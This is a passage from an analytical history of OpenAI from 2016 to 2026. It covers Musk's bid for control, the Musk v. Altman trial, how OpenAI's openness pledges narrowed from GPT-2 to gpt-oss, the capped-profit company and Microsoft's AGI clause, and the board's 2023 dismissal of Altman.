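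Discounts and gifts reduced OpenAI's costs. In September 2016 Altman sent Musk draft terms under which Microsoft would supply $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. Musk also asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for an early unit of a new supercomputer, describing OpenAI as a nonprofit trying to develop safe AGI, "and hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

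Accounts differ on whether Musk broke his word. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla told Fortune (2026) that Musk had committed a billion dollars and then reneged because he wanted to be in control. Khosla is not neutral, since his firm was an early investor in OpenAI's for-profit company. Musk said at the time that he refused to provide free funding for his co-founders' start-up. His promise was an offer in an email, and there is no sign that it became a contract.

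The best-documented outside gift came from Open Philanthropy, a funder backed mainly by Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In March 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its leader, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wanted to help shape how a leading lab handled safety and governance, and said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from the work its money paid for. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

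These ties are a fair reason to doubt that Open Philanthropy was completely impartial about the grant. But Open Philanthropy's plan had a better chance of working than Jaan Tallinn's investment in DeepMind, which gave him 1% of the shares and a duty to promote the company's success. Karnofsky joined the board of a nonprofit, where he could argue for caution without having to protect investors. If OpenAI had received $1 billion, the grant would have been 3% of its money. It was actually more than a fifth, so a threat to withhold further funding would have had some influence.

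### The argument over control in 2017

OpenAI's founders at first expected talent to matter most. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people and that huge computer clusters were less important. By June 2017 he had changed his mind. He estimated that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly, and that the smallest cluster a lab could use and stay competitive had become 10 to 100 times larger.

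OpenAI then had 600 graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, and Sutskever wanted 5,000. He estimated Google Brain had about 100,000. He thought AGI would eventually need less than $10 billion of hardware, but even $1 billion was several times what OpenAI ever raised in donations.

Musk, too, had begun to doubt the nonprofit. In December 2016 he told colleagues at Neuralink that setting OpenAI up as one might have been the wrong move, because it lacked urgency and wasn't on a path to catch DeepMind. In July 2017, after Musk sent around an article about China's plans for AI, Brockman proposed three stages. OpenAI would remain a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit company in 2018, and turn into a government project at some unknown date. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat some of the world's best players in one-on-one matches of the computer game Dota 2.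 Musk told the others that this was "the triggering event" for the next step.

They spent the next six weeks arguing about who would control the new company. According to *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), Musk demanded a majority of the shares, initial control of the board, and the post of chief executive. He reportedly said that he didn't care about the shares for himself but needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars. That September, Brockman and Sutskever proposed giving Musk the majority he wanted, with 51.2% of the shares, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11% each.

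Sutskever suggested three board seats for Musk and one for each of the others. Musk wanted four, which would give him a majority on a seven-member board. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly as new investors and independent directors joined and the board grew to twelve or sixteen. At sixteen, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes.

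Musk's rules for adding directors made that promise weaker than it sounded. A new director would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors, or six votes on a board of seven, so any two of Musk's four appointees could keep a newcomer out. If he filled his seats with loyal people, he could keep his majority for as long as he liked. Any two of the other three directors could also block newcomers, but the three together couldn't outvote Musk's four.

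Brockman and Sutskever had already raised the problem with Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk and his go-between with OpenAI. She reported in August that their one firm condition was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They were willing to let Musk be in charge for the first two or three years. Musk found this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company. That month he agreed to withhold his usual quarterly donation of $5 million.

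On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation to become the new OpenAI. Five days later Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which warned that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want it, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, though he admitted he hated the job. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI existed to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Hassabis might create one, and thought it would be foolish to build a company in which Musk could do the same.

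Musk had argued that Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever's greatest power was their ability to leave. They replied that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual. DeepMind's founders had a similar problem, since their threat to leave Google could work only while the lab still needed them.

Brockman and Sutskever were also uneasy about Altman. They asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motive. They admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had kept them from pressing harder on control.

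Musk replied within minutes that this was the final straw, and that he wouldn't fund OpenAI again until they firmly committed to staying with the nonprofit. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. He later told Zilis that Karnofsky was "irked" by the move towards a for-profit company and had possibly offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. If so, Open Philanthropy's board seat was giving it some influence within months of the grant.

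At the trial, Brockman described a meeting that year at which Musk stormed out after the others refused him absolute control. "I actually thought he was going to hit me," he said, according to TechCentral.ie's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026). Brockman's private journal was less favorable to OpenAI. He wrote that if they became a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

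OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) replies that Musk quoted the journal out of context and had himself wanted a for-profit company. The emails support OpenAI on the second point. But Musk's wish for a company he controlled doesn't settle whether Brockman later gave him assurances about the nonprofit without expecting to keep them.

### The Tesla proposal and Musk's exit

Musk next wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla, his car company. On 31 January 2018 he told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher whom Musk had hired away to Tesla the previous June, argued that OpenAI was burning cash and could not raise money on Google's scale. If it couldn't compete but kept publishing, he reasoned, it might make things worse, because Google could copy its advances for free. Building a product from scratch would distract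 the researchers. Tesla already had a supply chain and internet-connected cars, so OpenAI could help it develop self-driving and use the profits to fund AGI research.

Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever and said only Tesla had any hope of competing with Google, though he thought even that chance was small. OpenAI says he offered an immediate budget of $1 billion, which would then grow rapidly. But self-driving took far longer than the two or three years Karpathy had allowed. The plan would also have put OpenAI in much the same position as DeepMind, inside a public company that owed its shareholders a return. Brockman and Sutskever had raised this objection the previous September, when Musk wanted Tesla to buy a chip company that OpenAI was considering.

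Brockman answered that OpenAI should expand on its own and try its best to stay a nonprofit, because its "moral high ground" was its biggest tool. He wrote that OpenAI should refuse to destroy the world in a close race, since it wouldn't matter who won if everyone died. OpenAI put a related promise in its Charter that April. Brockman also predicted in the email that the lab would solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. OpenAI did not do so, and a lab that expects to solve safety that soon has less reason to slow down.

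The team didn't want to work for Tesla. Musk said goodbye to the staff on 20 February 2018 and left the board, publicly citing a possible conflict with Tesla's own AI work. His texts from that month with Zilis, who later joined OpenAI's board, suggest a less friendly parting. She asked whether she should stay close to OpenAI "to keep info flowing", and he told her to remain "close and friendly" while he tried to move three or four of its people to Tesla.

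In December 2018 Musk told Altman, Brockman and Sutskever that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately, and that without dramatic change its chance of being relevant was "0%. Not 1%." He was right about how much money OpenAI needed, and it soon sought that money from investors through a new company. But he was wrong about the result, because four years later Google was hurrying to catch up with ChatGPT.

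### Fear of Hassabis, and DeepMind's side

Time (2026) traces OpenAI's origin to a worry that Google would develop powerful AI and other billionaires would control it. The emails show that much of that worry was about DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In the exhibits from 2018, Zilis told Musk that a good future was very unlikely if nobody slowed Hassabis down, and that Musk had more power to do so than he realised. Musk doubted that he could slow him meaningfully. That July she passed on a rumour, heard partly from Altman, that some of Hassabis's colleagues met in a London coffee shop without their phones because they feared he was spying on them.

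Gossip from a competitor is very weak evidence about DeepMind. Hassabis's hope of finishing AGI in a single secluded project is a better reason for concern. But DeepMind's leaders began Project Mario, their attempt to win independence from Google, in the same year that Altman wrote to Musk about beating Google. Hoffman promised money for both Project Mario and OpenAI, and seems to have seen no contradiction in that.

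DeepMind's leaders and OpenAI's founders both feared that one person or company would control AGI, and both were trying to design a board that would prevent this. They might have had more success together, since DeepMind's leaders needed outside money and allies against Google at the time. OpenAI's founders instead treated Hassabis as the danger, and their fear of him helped persuade them that they needed to grow quickly. That fear also made Musk's demand for control easier to justify, until Brockman and Sutskever pointed out that giving him control would create the same danger.

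### Musk v. Altman

Musk founded a competing lab, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity he had paid for into a business that enriched them. The central legal question was whether his donations had created a charitable trust, a binding duty to use the money only for the stated purpose. Fortune (2025) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers strongly indicated that if they had created one, she would be inclined to stop OpenAI's company from leaving the nonprofit's control.

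In March 2025 the judge called the question a "toss-up". She found the early emails "highly suggestive" but not enough by themselves to show that Musk would probably win, and she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before a trial. In January 2026 she decided that a jury should hear the case. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the donations had no conditions attached and that the lab had needed a new structure to compete with Google DeepMind.

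The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. The judge kept the risk of human extinction out of it, although the founders had given each other that risk as a reason for starting OpenAI in 2015. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The time limits were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to the Free Press Journal. Ars Technica reported that the jury found Musk had known of the restructuring plans by 2021.

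The verdict form covered only the time limits (The Decoder, 2026), so the jurors never considered whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims. As a result, nobody has ruled on whether the 2015 emails and Musk's donations bound OpenAI to remain the kind of organisation he thought he was funding. A future donor who wants to hold a lab to its mission would be wise to put the conditions in a contract and sue promptly if the lab breaks them.

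Musk called the result a technicality. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that he promised to take the case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. News outlets don't appear to have reported a filing by early December 2026. An appeal would be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact. DW quotes Gonzalez Rogers saying that there was so much evidence for this jury's finding that she had been ready "to dismiss on the spot".

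## OpenAI's promise of openness and how it narrowed

Musk's complaint against OpenAI was at first partly about openness. His original lawsuit, filed in February 2024, asked the court to make OpenAI release all its research and technology to the public, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Sues OpenAI, Altman for Breaching Founding Mission*. Fortune (2024) reported his claim that a founding agreement required the lab to open its code. OpenAI's founding documents promised less than that, but Altman came close to promising it in interviews, and he had an argument for it.

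### The case for giving AI to everyone

In December 2015 the journalist Steven Levy asked Altman and Musk whether OpenAI's work might surpass human intelligence. Altman expected that it would, but said it would be open source and usable by everyone, not just Google. "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone," he promised. Levy then asked whether this would help a Dr Evil. Altman replied that most humans are good and can act together to contain such villains, and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He feared a single AI far more powerful than any other, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands.

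Six days after OpenAI's launch, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander quoted this exchange in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. He thought Altman and Musk were wrong to focus on Dr Evil, who can control his AI, because he doubted that the first people to build a superintelligence would be able to control it. He imagined instead a race between Dr Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If they start level, Dr Amoral wins, because skipping the tests saves years. Alexander's best hope was that the most talented researchers would see the danger and join Dr Good, giving him a head start. But if Dr Good publishes his work as he goes, Dr Amoral can download it and switch it on while Dr Good is still testing.

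Alexander accepted that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control. People would then have many AIs of similar ability and enough time to adjust them, so the main question would be who owned them. But he feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from animal level to far beyond human level within weeks. He pointed out that evolution took twenty million years to get from cows to early humans with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. If a few basic principles are enough for a machine as clever as a cow, going further might only require more simulated neurons.

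He also doubted that the danger OpenAI wanted to prevent justified sharing its research openly. If AI makes a company powerful slowly, the government can regulate the company or break it up. If AI could overpower a government before anyone reacted, and still obeyed its owner, Dr Evil would be a real threat, and OpenAI shouldn't give him its research.

This is a good argument against publishing the design of a superintelligence, but a weaker one against publishing research in 2015, because Dr Amoral needs a supercomputer as well as the plans. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander partly by pointing to the scale of computing that human-level AI would need. He wanted public opinion to turn against secret, large-scale AI projects. Computing costs did become the main obstacle, as OpenAI found in 2017,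 so its free research probably helped well-funded rivals more than lone fanatics. That was still a reason to worry, and *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that the lab's sharing of results made it easier for more organisations to compete closely with DeepMind, some of them perhaps less committed to safety.

### What Bostrom added

Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, separated the effects of openness over the next few years from its effects when advanced AI arrives. In the short term he thought almost any increase in openness was good, since copying software costs next to nothing and free code lets more people use it. He was less sure that a general rule of openness would speed up new research. Companies may invest less if they can't profit from their discoveries, but researchers who share results waste less time repeating one another's work.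 A lab also has a selfish reason to publish, because the best young researchers want to build a reputation and prefer employers who let them.

Bostrom's main worry about the long term was that shared code would make the race closer, leaving the leading developer less time to be careful. If making an AI safe takes six months of extra work after it is otherwise finished, a developer with a year's lead can do the work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead will be overtaken. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Openness would also serve Musk's aim of making it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself. Bostrom called his conclusions tentative, but he thought even the political effects of openness looked negative overall for anyone mainly trying to reduce existential risk.

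He was not persuaded that many AIs would keep one another in check. He noted that competition among *Homo sapiens* did little to protect the other human species that once lived beside them. A policy meant to produce many independent AIs could also give them all the same flaw if they were built from the same public code.

Bostrom thought a lab could be open about some things and closed about others. He thought sharing safety methods was clearly good. He also generally favoured openness about goals and governance, because competitors who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to rush. He thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects, since it helps society prepare but may also speed up the race. With science and source code, much depends on timing. Anything a lab publishes decades before AGI will have spread by the time AGI arrives anyway, so the lab could publish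 freely at first and stop later.

He analyzes science and code together and doesn't separately assess trained models, which soon became the most valuable thing a lab could release. Someone with only a paper needs programmers, data and computers to use it, and someone with the code still needs the data and computers. But if a lab releases open weights, the parameters a model learned in training, a user needs only a computer powerful enough to run the model, and can train away its safety restrictions. The lab also can't take the weights back once people have downloaded them.

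### Sutskever's email and what the public heard

Within a month of OpenAI's launch, its founders had privately agreed to publish their work at first and become less open later. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is missing from the published email, sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and the replies are in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

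Sutskever did not dispute the argument. He wrote that if a hard takeoff happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would make it easier for someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build unsafe AI. He thought OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He still considered sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

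That reply weakens Musk's later claim that OpenAI had agreed to open everything. But Sutskever gave only one reason for closing, which was safety as AGI got close. Musk did not agree that OpenAI could keep its research private in order to sell it.

The email also weakens the founders' public argument. Bostrom points out that a lab that can stop being open whenever it likes has not made a credible commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI. People who feared a monopoly would have to trust OpenAI's intentions, just as they already had to trust Google's.

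In June 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that they would have "an ongoing conversation" about what to open-source, but by December he was publicly telling Levy that OpenAI would open-source everything. OpenAI was more careful in its launch announcement, where it said only that it would strongly encourage researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code. In March 2016 Brockman drafted a reply to a Wired fact-checker who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He wrote that doing so was the best approach in the short term, but that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

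In a description of its mission from when it had about 60 staff, OpenAI promised not to keep information private "for private benefit", but said it expected to create formal processes for keeping some things private in the long term. An attentive reader could therefore have learned within a few years that the openness had limits. But the founders don't seem to have told the public that they valued openness partly as a way to attract staff, which researchers who took large pay cuts to join an open lab might have wanted to know.

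### How the wording changed

The promise got weaker in OpenAI's official documents between 2015 and 2021.

| Date | Document | OpenAI's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Certificate of incorporation | To "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" |
| 2016 and 2017 | Federal tax returns | To build AI as part of a larger community and openly share its plans and capabilities |
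| April 2018 | Charter | To publish most of its AI research for now, but less in future |
| 2018 | Federal tax return | The sentence about the community and open sharing is gone |
| April 2020 | Amended certificate | To "seek to distribute" its technology for the public benefit when applicable |
| 2021 | Federal tax return | To develop and deploy safe AI itself, where it had earlier wanted to help the world build it |

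The original certificate is attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the lab filed with California's charity regulator. In the certificate's sentence on open source, "seek to" requires only an attempt, and "when applicable" is left undefined. The bylaws attached to the same form don't make clear who would decide when it applied. They have headings for committees, officers and grants, but none for the rule Altman had described to Musk, that the board must approve any release of dangerous technology. Still, the certificate irrevocably dedicated OpenAI's property to its stated purposes, so the sentence on open source had some legal weight.

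The amended certificate replaced open source with distribution, which can include selling access to the technology. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter against OpenAI's restructuring plans, dates the amendment to 23 April 2020. The trial exhibit that Field lists as the articles of December 2015 has this later wording, but the founders' actual certificate doesn't mention AGI. Not For Private Gain notes that when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the new company had to adopt the nonprofit's mission as its public benefit goal. By then, that mission no longer included open source.

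The US tax authority can use a charity's tax returns to judge whether it still deserves its exemption. Simon Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's returns year by year in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, and Fortune (2026) found the same wording as he did in the early ones. In August 2017 OpenAI still told California that it wanted to openly share its plans and capabilities, although Sutskever and Musk had agreed nineteen months earlier that it should eventually share less.

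OpenAI made that agreement public in its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018. The company expected that "safety and security concerns" would reduce its traditional publishing, and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. This position is close to Bostrom's advice. The Charter doesn't mention the commercial reason for secrecy, which Karpathy had raised with Musk that January when he warned that open research helped Google for free.

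In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general to act against OpenAI. Their *Petition for Attorney General Action* accepts that there are reasons to worry about open-source AI, but argues that OpenAI dropped its commitment for profit. It also argues that OpenAI could not lawfully use money donated under its old purpose for a new one. The timing supports the claim about profit, since the amendment came thirteen months after OpenAI set up a company for investors and seven weeks before it began to sell access to its models. But Sutskever wanted to close the research eventually even when OpenAI had nothing to sell, so profit can't be the whole explanation. The 2026 trial ended without a ruling on the question.

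### GPT-2, the first model OpenAI held back

OpenAI first acted on the Charter's publication clause ten months after writing it. On 14 February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. GPT-2 could continue an opening sentence for several paragraphs, often fluently and sometimes nonsensically. OpenAI published a paper on the method and released the smallest of four versions. It withheld the three larger ones, the training data and the training code, because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It called the decision an experiment and quoted the Charter in support.

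| Date in 2019 | Version released | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | Small | 124 million |
| May | Medium | 355 million |
| 20 August | Large | 774 million |
| 5 November | Full | 1.5 billion |

Between stages, OpenAI looked for misuse and gave selected outside researchers early access to the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found news stories written by the model. Stories from the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the large version and 6.07 for the medium one, so the last increase in size added little credibility. A team at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist texts and got it to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI saw people discussing misuse on public forums but found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the model, and it released the full version.

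OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's writing about 95% of the time, and warned that this wasn't good enough to use alone. Suppose, for example, that one article in a hundred is machine-written and the detector is wrong 5% of the time in either direction. Among 10,000 articles, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones, but it would also flag 495 of the 9,900 written by people, so about five out of six flagged articles would be human-written.

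Many researchers thought OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 was overdone. Anima Anandkumar, a director of research at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work and spreading fear while stopping other scientists from reproducing it. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, thought GPT-2 was a fairly ordinary advance that journalists had made sound dangerous. News reports about an AI too dangerous to release brought OpenAI more attention than an ordinary paper would have. This publicity was useful to OpenAI, which announced its new company for investors less than a month later.

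The charge of needless secrecy is harder to judge. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, which may mean that its fears were exaggerated, that the delay helped, or that competent propagandists don't discuss their plans on public forums. The delay could only have been short. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduates of Brown University, released their own model of the same size, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. A malicious actor like Alexander's Dr Amoral could have trained one for the same amount.

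OpenAI also withheld the part that mattered least for a race to AGI, the model's weights. Keeping them private made spamming slightly harder. The public paper was more important to competitors because it showed that a simple model trained on much more text picks up skills such as translation and summarising without separate training for each. By Bostrom's reasoning, a lab worried about racing should have thought harder about publishing the paper.

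### From paid access to open weights again

OpenAI described GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, in a detailed paper in May 2020, but never released the weights. From June, customers could pay to use the model on OpenAI's computers, at first by invitation only. OpenAI said that selling access would fund its research, let small businesses use a model that few of them could run themselves, and allow it to cut off people who misused it. These were good reasons, and the last is a safety advantage over releasing the weights. But outside researchers could no longer examine OpenAI's newest model directly, and in September OpenAI licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft.

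OpenAI stopped sharing the science as well when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The model's technical report gave no information about its size, training data or methods, and cited both competition and safety as reasons. Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in its early years, because it made no sense to open-source something that would become so powerful. He had written the same to Musk in 2016. But he also said that competition was still a more important reason than safety, so by its chief scientist's account OpenAI was now keeping information private for private benefit, which it had once promised not to do.

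Competition later led OpenAI to become somewhat more open again. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public one. Asked about open models a few days later, Altman said he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history". On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. The licence lets anyone use and modify them, but OpenAI did not release the training data.

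Before the release, OpenAI's researchers deliberately trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They concluded that it still fell short of the level OpenAI counts as high risk, and that it added little to what other open models could already do. Testing a model this way is sensible because nobody can withdraw its weights after release. The comparison with other open models is less reassuring, because if every lab measures its release against what is already available, the accepted level of risk can rise a little each time without anyone deciding that it should. Two days after the release, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a stronger model, and kept its weights private.

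DeepMind published a great deal, though it never promised to open everything, and it too has become more secretive. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab had tightened its internal review of papers and could hold back strategically important ones on generative AI for six months. Some researchers told the newspaper that the lab was reluctant to publish work that helped competitors or made Google's Gemini models look bad. Google releases open weights for Gemma, a family of smaller models, but keeps Gemini's weights private.

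In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best closed ones. Anyone with enough hardware can run a very capable AI, which is part of what Altman promised in 2015, although most of the open models have come from other companies. His argument about bad actors depended on AIs having roughly equal power, and a lead of some months may or may not be small enough for that. In 2026 Altman published a new statement of OpenAI's principles, which includes commitments against concentrating power over AI in any one organisation, including OpenAI, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years*. The statement also says OpenAI may at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", so the lab can still decide when to be less open.

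## OpenAI's move from nonprofit to company, 2019 to 2026

When Musk left in February 2018, OpenAI's leaders believed that AGI would take far more computing than their donors were paying for. In July 2017, Sutskever had estimated that the hardware would cost less than $10 billion, but the nonprofit only ever raised about $135 million. According to emails that OpenAI published, Sutskever wanted to expand to 5,000 graphics processors next, which would cost at most $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million to run them for a year. But he also wrote that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially. If a $12 million bill tripled every year, it would reach nearly $9 billion after six years.

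Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that the people he and Sutskever had approached were willing to donate, but had a "very large appetite" for investing. Someone who would give away $10 million may invest ten times as much if they hope to get it back. The founders also considered selling a digital currency, as SingularityNET had just done, but Musk objected that it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

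In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively. A nonprofit of that size could have kept doing safety research for a long time, but it couldn't compete with Google to build AGI, and its leaders weren't willing to give up that goal.

### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, and said it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years. It called OpenAI LP a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and anything beyond that would go to the original nonprofit. Most of the staff, about 100 people, now worked for the company.

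The nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose first legal duty was to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter. Investors and employees signed documents accepting that this duty came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. The documents opened with a large purple warning box. Only a minority of the directors could hold stakes at any time, and those who did couldn't vote on matters where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts.

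On paper, this was close to what DeepMind's leaders were asking Google for in Project Mario, since OpenAI's directors could turn down a profitable project they thought unsafe. OpenAI got these terms because it wrote them before it took investors' money, whereas DeepMind's founders tried to negotiate theirs after they had sold the company.

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. In TechCrunch's example, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake earned $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $500 million. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable investments in history, which its leaders thought it might.

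OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower caps. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on LessWrong, explains that OpenAI negotiated each cap separately, and that Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". In 2023 The Economist reported a rule change that would raise the caps by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate a cap doubles in less than four years, so a promise to humanity that depended on the caps would have lost value each year. OpenAI never published a full list of the caps, and outsiders couldn't work out how much the nonprofit might receive.

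### Microsoft and the meaning of AGI

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. Brockman said that OpenAI could choose which technologies to license and would refuse any licence that went against its mission.

Under the contract, a great deal of money depended on whether a system counted as AGI. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and OpenAI's board would decide when the lab had built it. The definition doesn't specify how much work counts as "most" or how to measure whether a system outperforms people at it. The board also wasn't neutral, because declaring AGI would stop Microsoft from getting rights to the new technology.

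In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 to define AGI as the point when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. Profit is easier to measure, but it has little to do with intelligence. A system could outdo people at nearly everything and still fail the test because competition kept prices low.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would also keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly about 20% (Transformer, *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*), until the panel verified AGI. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's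 cloud services.

Six months later, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the link between payments and AGI. Under the agreement OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, regardless of technological progress. Willison (2026) traces the history of the AGI clause up to this change.

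The clause had once served the mission, because it left the nonprofit free to decide that nobody should sell AGI. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) calls the loss of that right "poignant", because OpenAI had set up a company in 2019 only to pay for building AGI that the nonprofit would govern. One advantage of the simpler contract is that OpenAI's directors no longer have a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft no longer has one to dispute the declaration.

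### The board dismisses Altman, November 2023

By late 2023 the nonprofit's board formally had more power than almost any other board in the technology industry. It could dismiss the chief executive, and investors had no vote. In October 2022 Altman had drafted a text to Musk explaining that the structure also "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety".

The board had shrunk to six people. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, a policy researcher, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On Friday 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

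Microsoft, which had by then committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of Altman's dismissal minutes before the public did. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Within five days of the dismissal, Altman had agreed to return, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had agreed to leave the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him.

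The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI and found that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about product safety or the pace of research. It concluded that the board had the authority to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct did not require it. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. Toner has since said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If she is right, the dismissal was indirectly about safety, because a board can't oversee a lab if it can't rely on what the chief executive tells it.

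One explanation for the reversal is that the directors handled Altman's firing badly. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written them a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, but they didn't show this evidence to the staff. They hadn't prepared Microsoft or found a lasting successor, and they appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Employees had to choose between a leader they knew and four directors who wouldn't explain themselves. A board that had prepared its case might have kept enough employees to survive.

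The other explanation is that the board's legal power never had much practical force, because investors and staff controlled what OpenAI needed to operate. Microsoft supplied the computers. Employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed without Altman. Under the investment terms, the board could make investors accept a loss, but it couldn't make employees stay. Toner and McCauley made a similar argument in The Economist in 2024, writing that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves when doing so conflicts with profit.

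The second explanation seems stronger, though one case can't settle it. A better-run dismissal might have divided the staff, but those who stayed would still have needed new investors and Microsoft's computers. Brockman and Sutskever had told Musk in 2017 that their ability to leave would give them little power once OpenAI was on track to AGI, but in 2023 the employees' ability to leave decided the outcome. DeepMind's founders had to seek $5 billion before they could threaten to leave Google, whereas Microsoft offered OpenAI's staff jobs and computers within a weekend.

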